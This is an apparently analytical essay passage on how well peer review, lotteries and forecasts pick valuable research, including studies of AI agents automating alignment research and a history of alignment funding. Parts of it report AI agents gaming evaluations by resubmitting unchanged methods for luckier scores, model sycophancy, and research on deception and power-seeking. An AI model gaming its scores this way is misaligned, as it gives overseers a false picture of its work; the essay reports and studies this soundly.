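Every limit in the table is well above 0.2, the rough estimate of how well scores predict citations at the NIH and ICLR. Reviewers' disagreement therefore explains only part of why forecasts are poor, especially at machine-learning conferences. The rest must come from shared but mistaken criteria, or from events no reviewer could foresee.

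Reducing disagreement could still be worthwhile. Averaging more reviewers' scores removes some of the random error in a panel's score, so r rises with the square root of the reliability. If three NIH reviewers have an r of 0.2, twelve would have about 0.32. At s = 2, that would raise the value of choosing from 1.9 to 2.6 times that of a lottery, but at s = 0.5 only from 1.2 to 1.3.

Funders can find more reviewers by asking applicants to review one another's proposals. *Applicants as reviewers* describes a trial in which applicants wrote 1,387 reviews of 140 proposals, about ten per proposal. Their average scores were very similar to those of a panel that reviewed the 70 shortlisted proposals. But two groups can give the same average score and still disagree about which proposals are best. The applicants spent 1,763 hours reviewing, and the panel spent 279.

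Choosing different reviewers seems less promising. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that reviewers' expertise, experience, similarity to one another and other factors mostly had small effects on agreement. Agreement is not always low, though. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* found high agreement among experts judging proposals for a large European research programme, even before they met to discuss them.

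### Agreement on the best and the worst

A defender of panels can reply that most disagreement concerns borderline cases, where a mistake matters little, and that reviewers agree about the best and worst applications. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) provide some support for this in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*. They simulated slightly different versions of 45 Australian medical-research panels by resampling the members' scores, so that some members counted more than once and others not at all.

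Of 2,705 proposals, 61% never won funding in the simulations, 29% sometimes did and 9% always did. The panels had actually funded 620 of the proposals, and 59% of those missed out in some simulations. Panel members therefore agreed on most of the rejections but on fewer than half of the funded proposals.

The 59% figure includes any proposal that lost in even one simulated panel, so many of these grants may have been fairly safe. But all the scores came from people who had heard the same discussion, and Graves and colleagues expected that a truly independent panel would disagree more.

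Much of the disagreement at NeurIPS also concerned borderline papers. Area chairs, who oversee each paper's reviews, could mark a decision as one that might go either way. Counting those cases as agreement lowers the share of inconsistent decisions in 2021 from 23% to 16%. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about papers with split decisions, they said in 48% of replies that the paper was borderline and that there was no real disagreement.

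But the committees agreed little about which papers were best. One selected 29 papers for special presentation and the other selected 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Most of these selections were "spotlights", a rank above ordinary acceptance and below a full talk. When one committee chose a paper as a spotlight, the other rejected it 54% of the time, about the same as the 51% for ordinary accepted papers. The other committee accepted all six papers selected for full talks, but six is a small sample.

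An overlap of three papers is still three to four times what chance would produce, whereas the full lists of accepted papers overlapped only about twice as much as chance would predict. The chairs also considered how broadly a paper would appeal when they chose spotlights and talks. If they had taken the papers with the highest average scores, about a quarter of the two lists would have matched, according to Arbuzov and colleagues' reading of the 2021 data. That is about eight times the overlap expected by chance. Scores can therefore be informative about the best papers even when two committees' top choices mostly differ.

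Grant reviewers also agree more about weak applications than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applied a hypothetical funding threshold to pairs of reviewers. The two reviewers agreed about whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of this gap, because reviewers who reject most applications will often happen to reject the same ones. An older study that Wang cites found that the top-ranked proposal in a competition would have missed the cutoff 9 to 35% of the time, depending on which two reviewers judged it.

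The evidence therefore supports a quality check more strongly than ranking the applications that pass. However, a check for weak research may miss harmful research. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. A funder that relies on reviewers to remove dangerous projects from a lottery may need to train them for that task.

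### Lotteries in practice

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses lotteries mainly to break ties. It tried them in a fellowship scheme for junior researchers from 2018 to 2020, then allowed them in all its schemes. A draw takes place only when the money runs out partway through a group of equally good proposals. SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* reports that this affected 9 of 278 proposals in a March 2021 round of project funding, and that people had generally accepted such decisions during the trial.

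Heyard and colleagues proposed a more systematic way of choosing which proposals enter the Swiss lottery. Their method estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, based on how much the panel members' scores vary. Proposals whose range includes the funding line enter the lottery. They used narrow ranges, with only a 50% chance of containing the true rank, and call this a political choice to keep the lotteries small.

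New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced a lottery in 2015 for its Explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas that might transform a field. Applications must pass a peer-review check before they enter the draw. The published evidence Wang cites is a 2020 survey in which applicants favoured the lottery by roughly two to one. This is evidence that applicants find the lottery acceptable, but it doesn't measure the research the lottery produced.

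Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has used random selection since 2017, including for unconventional ideas. Wang notes that funders' lotteries generally include only applications that have passed a quality threshold, so ideas that reviewers find implausible may never enter the draw.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has the clearest recent results. Since 2022 it has awarded its small research grants, worth up to £10,000, by lottery among applications that academic assessors judge to be of high quality. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applicants, award-holders and universities became more diverse over the first three years. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*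 (2025) reports that rejected applicants were also more accepting of the result.

These results concern fairness and participation, and they compare the scheme before and after the change, so other trends may explain some of the difference. A more diverse pool of applicants would also produce a more diverse group of winners under any even-handed method, and the lottery may have worked mainly by persuading more people to apply.

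The effect of lotteries on cost is less clear. In the Australian round that Graves and colleagues studied, applicants bore 85% of the total cost, while reviewing accounted for 9% and administration for 5%. A lottery that keeps the same application form and quality check can save only part of the reviewing and administration costs. It saves more if applicants put less effort into their proposals, as Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts, but it may cost more if it attracts many more applications.

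No funder appears to have followed enough randomly chosen and panel-chosen grants for long enough to compare how many hits each method produced. The existing schemes are poorly suited to this comparison. The Swiss draws involve few proposals, all of which the panel had already judged equal. The British Academy replaced its old method of choosing winners, so it has no panel-chosen group from the same rounds. Comparing lottery winners with losers would show how much difference a grant makes to a researcher, but not whether a panel would have chosen better winners.

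### Why counting hits takes so many grants

Suppose a funder runs a trial in which it awards half of its grants to the top 10% of applications by panel score and the other half by a lottery among all applications. If the panel's r is 0.2, the panel's grants produce hits at roughly twice the lottery's rate in the log-normal model.

If a share p of the lottery's grants and a share q of the panel's grants become hits, the trial needs about 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)² grants per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

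| Definition of a hit | Lottery's hit rate | Panel's hit rate | Grants needed for each method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of projects | 10% | 17% | 350 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 2.2% | 1,650 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.27% | 10,000 |

The British Academy made 212 awards in one round in 2025. At that size, a trial that looked for top-1% projects would need about 16 rounds, and the funder would then have to wait until the last projects' results could be judged. With 100 grants for each method, the lottery would equal or beat the panel about a third of the time, even if the panel were more than twice as good at finding hits.

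A trial can compare typical results much sooner. About 125 grants per method would be enough to detect the difference in the average logarithm of value. But typical results could mislead a hits-based funder, as in the earlier example of the timid panel.

A better design might be to have reviewers score every application, set the scores aside, and award all the grants by lottery. The funder could then test whether the scores predicted the results, without the range restriction that weakens most existing studies. About 190 grants would give the funder an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. The funder would have to support some applications that its reviewers considered poor, and it would still need thousands of grants to learn whether the scores had identified the rarest successes.

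## Forecasts of results in machine learning

Researchers can test forecasts of machine learning results sooner than forecasts of grant outcomes, because many of the experiments finish within hours or weeks and give a numerical result.

A forecaster in machine learning might predict whether an experiment will work, whether other researchers will cite the paper, or whether the result will affect the outcome a funder cares about. A paper can succeed in one of these ways and fail in another. Church and colleagues observe that the most-cited papers often supply datasets, benchmarks, tools or surveys that help others make progress, and are rarely the best work on their topic. Direct tests of forecasts have so far covered only experimental success, reviewers' opinions and citations, and not whether results affect the outcomes funders care about.

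### Which of two ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked language models and human experts which of two research ideas would outperform the other on more *benchmarks*, or standard tests. The ideas might be two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, which means getting it to answer requests it should refuse. To make the comparison fair, both ideas in a pair came from the results of a single conference paper. This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

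OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged 51.9% of the test pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. After training on the older pairs, and with a tool for searching earlier papers, it judged 77% correctly. Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs to 25 experts in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five experts judged each pair, taking nine minutes on average, and the majority vote determined the group's answer.

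| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct | 95% range | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | 35–63% | about 0 |
| Trained system | The same 45 | 64.4% | 50–77% | 0.44 |
| Trained system | 1,585 | 77.0% | 75–79% | 0.75 |
| Trained system | 33 unpublished | 63.6% | 47–78% | 0.42 |

The ranges are calculated as if the pairs were independent. The last column shows the correlation between forecasts and results that would give the same accuracy if both followed bell curves. By this rough conversion, the trained system's forecasts have a correlation of 0.75 with results, far above the roughly 0.2 that review scores seem to have with citations.

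A forecaster with a correlation of 0.2, about that of a typical review panel, would get only 56% of pairs right, which is well within the experts' range. The test therefore can't distinguish experts who know that much from experts who know nothing. The trained system got seven more of the same pairs right than the experts did, which could be luck.

The experts disagreed a lot, though. Each expert's answer matched the majority's 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between committees at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so each of five people tossing coins would match the majority 69% of the time.

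The scoring rule was stricter for the models than for the experts. Wen and colleagues asked a model about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted it right only if it answered correctly both times. A model that guessed afresh each time would be right only 25% of the time. The untrained GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some useful knowledge that it applied inconsistently. The model is also old now, so its failure is weak evidence about current models.

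A model can also seem to predict results that it actually remembers from published papers. To prevent this, every test pair included at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search tool could retrieve only earlier papers. This probably rules out most leakage, although some papers circulate before publication.

The unpublished ideas are a cleaner test, but they provided only 33 comparisons, each between a new idea and an existing method. Random guessing would do at least as well as the system about one time in twelve. Most of the new ideas seem to have brought little improvement, so a forecaster that always picked the existing method might also have scored well.

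Published papers have another bias. They usually report that their own method won, so a system could do well by recognising the new method, without any foresight. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won, and that adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the system to choose them. But accuracy fell to 62% when the winning idea was less tailored to a particular kind of problem than its rival. The data also leave out ideas that failed so badly that nobody published them.

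Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering brought accuracy back down to 48%. The more accurate version gave only a verdict, so a grant panel would have to trust its advice without seeing any reasoning.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Leaderboard results are often public, so accuracy on these pairs is evidence of forecasting ability only if the results appeared after the model's original training data ended.

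### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

The unpublished ideas came from a project described in full in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). NLP researchers wrote some of the ideas, and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest. After reviewers rated the ideas, 43 other researchers each carried out one, drawn at random from those on topics they had chosen. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which new reviewers rated without knowing where the ideas came from.

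Like the last trial suggested in the previous section, this design avoids range restriction, because ideas with poor ratings were as likely to be tested as the others. Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out, but only one did so because the idea was unworkable.

The table shows average ratings from 1 to 10 before and after the work, and the correlation between the two ratings across ideas.

| Rating | Human ideas | AI ideas | Correlation, human ideas | Correlation, AI ideas |
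|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The "excitement" rating is closest to what a funder wants to know, because the form asked whether the work would be influential and change the field. None of the correlations is high, but with 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, chance could move any of them by about 0.4 in either direction. A true correlation of 0.2 would fit most of these results.

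The stronger finding is that the AI's ideas lost much more of their appeal than the human ones. A funder choosing by expected effectiveness would have favoured the AI's ideas, but these turned out no better than the human ones, and perhaps slightly worse. This resembles the earlier model in which some applications impress a panel for reasons unrelated to their value. Applicants can now use language models to write proposals, so panels may make such errors more often.

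Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that without good results there might not even be a paper. After the experiments, reviewers paid more attention to weak comparisons, poorly chosen measures and high computing costs. Some AI proposals were also too ambitious to carry out in full. Six included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores of the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

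All the ideas were language-model prompting methods that one person could test within three months. Reviewers might do better or worse with larger projects, and newer models may produce better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Researchers may know more about the promise of their own work than any reviewer does. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors with several submissions to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning to rank their own papers by quality. The authors ranked them just after the submission deadline, before seeing any reviews. Su and colleagues then counted citations over 16 months for 1,527 papers ranked by 797 authors.

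Papers that authors ranked first received 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked last. Most of the difference was in the tail. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for first-ranked papers and 6 for last-ranked ones, but first-ranked papers were about three times as likely to pass 100 citations.

Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author. Each author could rank only one paper first, so at most 797 of the 1,527 papers could have been ranked first, and chance would put 11 or 12 of the 22 in that group. Authors' rankings therefore help predict which papers will be highly cited, but they make finding one only about 50% more likely.

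Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict their papers' citations better than reviewers do. The table shows the average citations for each author's highest-rated and lowest-rated papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the final review scores.

| Basis for comparison | Accepted papers | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 against 13.8 | 12.4 against 6.4 |
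| Review score | 25.6 against 17.6 | 10.0 against 9.2 |

Among accepted papers, the authors' advantage depends on a single paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other work. If that paper counts once in each average, the averages without it become about 24 against 14 for authors' rankings and 26 against 14 for review scores. The authors' advantage among rejected papers doesn't depend on one outlier, although review scores carried some information there too in Wang's larger sample.

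Authors may also help make their predictions come true by promoting the papers they favour. Su and colleagues found similar results when they excluded self-citations, and argue that publicity at the conference came too late to explain the earliest citations. But more than half of the papers were online before their authors saw the reviews, so promotion could have started months before the conference.

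For a funder, the main limitation is that authors ranked finished papers, after seeing whether their experiments worked. Grant applicants don't have that information. The rankings also compare papers by the same author, so they don't help a funder choose between two applicants. A funder could ask an applicant with several plans which one is best, but the applicant might name the plan least likely to be funded elsewhere. The 2023 rankings came from a survey, but the conference planned to use authors' rankings in its decisions for the first time in 2026, which could give authors more reason to rank strategically.

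### From a good score to a result that matters

A training method might be the best at stopping chatbots from flattering their users and still be worth little, because companies already have an adequate fix or because the method fails on more capable systems.

Suppose a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.75 with experimental success, and experimental success has a correlation of 0.3 with the logarithm of value. The trained system's predictions seem to meet the first condition, but nobody appears to have measured the correlation between success and value for alignment research. If the predictions contain no other information about value, their correlation with its logarithm is 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.23. In that case, even a very good forecaster of experiments would help a funder predict value only about as well as the weaker forecast in the log-normal model. That would still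 be useful if value is very heavy-tailed.

### Trying ideas instead of choosing among them

AI agents now let some alignment researchers try many ideas cheaply instead of predicting which will work, as Microsoft did at Bing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known problems, including deception and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. The study's title on Anthropic's blog is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

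For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce it. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It repeated this for up to 48 hours, using what it and the other agents had learned. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

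For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test or revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven problems, no human idea improved the safety score without damaging other abilities. Experienced researchers evidently find it hard to predict what will work, even on problems they have published about.

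The result is not evidence that the agents had better judgement, because their best method came from about 150 attempts, while the human researchers had about four ideas per problem. If both groups' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four about 1.0. The agents could also learn from each attempt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of so many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' success, and they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. But the top method for every problem also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

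Trying many ideas was also cheap. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, excluding training of the small models. A researcher who spent the full eight hours on one idea cost $1,200.

To test whether human guidance would help, Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that picking the right starting point matters little when trials are cheap and quick. However, every run began with a survey of human research, and in a single comparison, removing that survey reduced the agents' score from 29% to 21% of the possible improvement. The agents may therefore have been using human judgement already in the literature.

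An earlier experiment produced a different result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

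In that experiment, giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a higher final score than letting all nine choose for themselves. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. Many of the directions that succeeded were ones the researchers had expected to fail. This is an anecdote rather than a scored set of forecasts, but it supports spreading trials across unlikely ideas when each trial requires few resources.

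Seeking novelty had mixed results in Chen and colleagues' study. In two extra runs, agents could test only methods that another model rated as new enough. The winning methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the new method was much better at reducing power-seeking but worse at reducing sycophancy.

Trial and error also depends on a trustworthy score. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. With enough attempts, a search for the best method can end up selecting the one whose score has the largest error, which is the problem Thomas and Kwa described.

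### Questions without a reliable score

Some central alignment questions have no known measure that agents could safely optimise. Chen and colleagues give the examples of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI systems on work that people can't fully check, and of getting a model to reveal what it knows when nobody else knows the answer. In both cases, an evaluator would need the knowledge that the method is supposed to supply.

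*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment includes many tasks whose results are hard to judge. Automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned their next system. Running more trials would not solve this, because the same mistaken judgement would determine which trials counted as successes.

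The weak-to-strong experiment is an attempt to avoid this problem. The weak model stands in for a human supervisor and the strong model for a system more capable than people. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can score the results, but the scores are useful only to the extent that this analogy holds. When they tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents used to find them.

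There are also no benchmarks for failures that nobody has seen yet, or that were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' fixes would survive extensive further training. Funders face the harder question of whether a fix will hold in a future system under conditions its developers did not foresee, and nobody can test this until the system exists.

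Other failures are measurable but slow to appear. A model might misbehave only after working on a task for days, so each trial takes days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues propose training forecasters to decide which of these slow experiments to run first, building on Wen and colleagues' comparison of ideas. Predictions would be most useful there, because each one could save days of testing.

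The weak-to-strong researchers expect that as agents take over proposing and testing methods, the main bottleneck in alignment will become designing good evaluations. A funder could support people to build these evaluations, but it would still have to judge which ones measure something important, and running more trials against the same evaluations would not settle that.

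## What was foreseen in the history of alignment research

Some judgements about the importance of alignment research are now old enough to compare with what happened next.

### Judging by what people wrote at the time

A fair comparison uses only what people wrote before anyone knew the outcome. In experiments in the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events. Those who learned how an event ended judged that ending more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Researchers who remember always expecting a method to work may be making the same mistake in good faith.

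Choosing cases in hindsight also hides how often experts praised work that never became important. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers, ten of which become important, and an expert praises 100 of them at the time, including five of the ten. A history of the ten important papers would show that the expert recognised half of them, but would leave out the other 95 that the expert praised. A funder who followed the expert would find important work five times as often as one who chose at random, but 19 out of 20 choices would still not become important.

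Alignment researchers have published thousands of speculative posts, so searching old writing will probably turn up something that resembles almost any later result. Such a prediction would have helped a funder only if the funder could have picked it out from the others at the time.

The four cases below are all famous, so they are a biased sample and can't show how often foresight succeeds. They do show whether people foresaw that a person would do important work, that a research area would matter, or that an experiment would have a particular result.

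### A donor's yearly reviews

From 2016 to 2021, one donor reviewed AI safety research each year and published the reviews on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The donor likened the task to a securities analyst's and compared each organisation's published research with its budget. The early reviews gave the donor's decision in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

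These reviews are the best continuous record of what an informed outsider thought at the time. The donor who wrote them was not neutral, having been a summer fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which specialises in mathematical alignment research, and having friends at most of the other organisations. The table shows the work the donor liked best in the first three editions and where the money went.

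| Year | Work the donor praised most | Where the donor gave or planned to give |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, three mathematical papers wholly or partly from MIRI, and work on AI systems that people can safely interrupt | MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with a smaller gift to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |
| 2017 | Learning from human preferences | MIRI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, with a much smaller gift to the forecasting group AI Impacts |
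| 2018 | Seven "excellent" papers, including two from OpenAI on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute |

Some of these choices look good now. The donor called *Concrete Problems* arguably the best paper of 2016, and it later received thousands of citations. Companies came to use learning from human preferences as part of training chatbots. In 2019 the donor also praised a paper on learned optimisation, about whether training could produce a system that pursues goals of its own. That question later became central to research on deceptive AI.

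But the donor was judging finished papers, and some were already successful. A White House policy document had mentioned *Concrete Problems* before the 2016 review came out. By the end of 2017, the donor knew of about 95 papers that addressed the problems that *Concrete Problems* set out.

In the reviews, the donor also paid little attention to some work that later became prominent. The 2019 edition had 19 topic tags for papers, including decision theory and ethical theory but not *interpretability*, the study of how models reach their answers. Interpretability has since become one of the largest areas of alignment research. OpenAI researchers also trained a language model on human preferences in 2019, a step towards today's chatbots, but this was not among the four works the donor described under OpenAI that year.

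Donors often gave money to different groups from the ones whose research they praised. The donor's favourite paper of 2017 came from OpenAI and DeepMind, which had so much money that small donations seemed pointless. A donor can therefore correctly judge which research is best but be unable to make more of it happen. Open Philanthropy, which had far more to spend, did fund OpenAI that year and got a seat on its board.

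The donor assumed that an organisation's output would be fairly stable from year to year, so its past papers would be a guide to future ones. This assumption soon failed for MIRI. Its papers impressed the donor in 2016, but 2017 looked like a "down year", and in 2018 MIRI published almost nothing because it had decided to keep most results private. The donor stopped giving to MIRI after many years of support.

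By 2018 the donor had also decided to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, with no application process. The donor thought the usual arrangement, paying in advance for uncertain output, was not the best one.

The donor's negative judgements are harder to score because most of them are missing. The donor believed that some work on making present systems safer was probably speeding up the arrival of dangerous ones, but declined to name the papers. The donor also followed what they called a "non-aggression convention" against criticising weak research. This had a drawback, because people the donor respected sometimes admired papers that the donor thought were plainly bad. At other times, the donor learned only by chance that respected colleagues had good arguments against a paper the donor had admired.

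### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described a way to train an AI system on a goal that nobody could write down precisely. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the system and chose the better one in each pair. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the system then learned to act in ways the second model predicted the person would prefer. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

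The donor called this possibly their favourite paper of the year and said it worked significantly better than they had expected. Paul Christiano, its first author, had been writing for some time about using people to train AI systems that would then help train others. The donor had found the idea interesting but remote from mainstream machine learning, and now considered it a promising way to bring safety into ordinary AI research.

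That was a good forecast about a research area, although the donor did not foresee ChatGPT, the product that would make the method famous. In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to language models in a paper on following instructions. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, used a similar method, and other companies soon trained their chatbots on human preferences too.

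Even after 2017, the donor was more excited about other ideas. In 2018 they gave their highest praise to *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and *amplification*, in which a person answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to AI assistants. When DeepMind set out a research plan based on learning from human judgements, the donor thought DeepMind's commitment to the plan was bigger news than the ideas in it. A funder that followed the donor's enthusiasm would have backed the right people but might have given too little to the most widely used idea.

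Successful researchers were easier to predict. In 2016 the donor wrote that they were optimistic about what Jan Leike would produce at DeepMind, based on his mathematical work, including a paper on how AI agents can reason about one another. Within a year he was an author of the 2017 human-preferences paper, and he later co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 paper. The donor also said that the 2017 paper's success should perhaps have been no surprise, because Christiano and Dario Amodei had both worked on *Concrete Problems*. Judging the donor's record would require counting all the other researchers they praised, but the forecast about Leike was at least written down in advance.

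People still dispute whether the work did good. Critics argue that it turned an awkward text generator into a popular product, which attracted money to the race to build more capable systems. They also doubt that it solves the main alignment problem, because it trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, and people can be wrong or easily flattered. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o model flattered users excessively for a period, which OpenAI blamed partly on training that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

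In January 2023, Christiano defended his work by arguing that researchers needed a simple way of training on human judgements before they could study harder cases, in which people can't judge an answer without help. He also thought the method had done little to speed up AI. In his view, training models to imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and companies would soon have started using human preferences anyway.

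The second argument weakens the case for the benefits as well as the case for the harm. If other researchers would have produced the same method a year later, the original work brought forward both its safety uses and its commercial uses by only a year. The work did much more good than harm only if that extra year of experience was worth more to people working on safety than to people building products. That might be true if, for instance, early practice with human feedback was the only way to learn where it fails. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI and DeepMind had not pursued the idea.

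The donor's 2017 review praised the human-preferences paper, but it also warned against giving much credit to work that improved safety only locally and might accelerate dangerous AI. The donor apparently did not think the warning applied to the paper, which was their favourite. A funder in 2017 could therefore have known that the area was promising and that such work could backfire, but not whether the benefit or the harm would be larger. If the harm was larger, predicting the method's importance more accurately would only have led funders to do more damage.

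### MIRI's mathematical programme

MIRI was trying to work out what it means for a machine to reason well, especially about itself, before anyone built one that was dangerously capable. Its researchers looked for places where existing theories of rational choice fail and tried to repair them. The donor thought that almost nobody else would do this work, and that its value depended heavily on whether MIRI's long-term view of AI was right.

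In 2016 Open Philanthropy asked outside researchers to assess MIRI's papers. After discussing the reviews, it had the impression that the papers were about what an able graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, but it still gave MIRI $500,000. The donor found this verdict equivocal and complained that the assessment did not compare MIRI with any other organisation that could have used the money.

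Open Philanthropy also gave special attention to papers by recent recruits, because a new grant would pay for more people like them. The donor thought this was a mistake, because an organisation whose founders had become less productive could hide the decline by hiring good newcomers, much as a company can hide problems in its main business by buying faster-growing companies.

In September 2016, MIRI published its most admired result, logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI imagined a market in which traders buy and sell bets on such statements, and required prices that no trader with limited computing power can exploit for unlimited gains. Many properties of good reasoning follow from this single requirement. The donor considered the paper very impressive, but admitted to not following the mathematics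 of some of MIRI's other work that year.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 7.5 times its earlier grant. Open Philanthropy said this was largely because one reviewer was impressed with logical induction. The decision resembles a golden ticket, in that one expert's strong support outweighed a lukewarm consensus. It also shows how quickly an assessment can change when it depends on an organisation's single best result.

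MIRI's spending rose from about $1.75 million in 2016 to $6 million in 2019, while its published output fell. In 2017 it began a new, mostly private research programme, separate from the mathematics that Open Philanthropy had assessed. In 2020 it announced that this programme had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In early 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

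MIRI's later pessimism doesn't show that the reviewers of 2016 were right and the enthusiast of 2017 was wrong, because the reviewers were judging the quality of the papers and the pessimism had more to do with how fast AI was advancing. Logical induction may be as good a piece of mathematics as its admirers thought and still have played no visible part in how companies train their models.

The donor's 2016 review contains a better forecast of what went wrong. The donor wrote that developers might well build general AI in a way that made MIRI's plan unworkable, for instance if the answer was "just to add enough layers to your neural net". That fairly describes much of the progress since then. The donor still gave slightly more to MIRI than to the Future of Humanity Institute, whose work they thought more likely to be useful, because nobody else would do MIRI's work and it would be vital if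 MIRI's view turned out to be right.

The outcome can't show whether that was a bad bet. Suppose a supporter had given the programme a 10% chance of success and a sceptic 1%. They would have put the chance of failure at 90% and 99%, so a failure favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1. A funder would need to see the results of dozens of similar long shots before it could tell whose forecasts to trust.

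MIRI may also have had effects outside its main programme. The donor listed the 2019 paper on learned optimisation under MIRI, although some of its authors worked elsewhere. The paper took MIRI's way of thinking about AI systems, as agents with goals, and applied it to systems that developers produce by ordinary training. Judging MIRI only by its plan to build a mathematical foundation would miss this contribution, for which MIRI deserves part of the credit.

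### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to understand one neuron at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that is trained to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Each item, called a feature, ideally stands for one idea that people can recognise.

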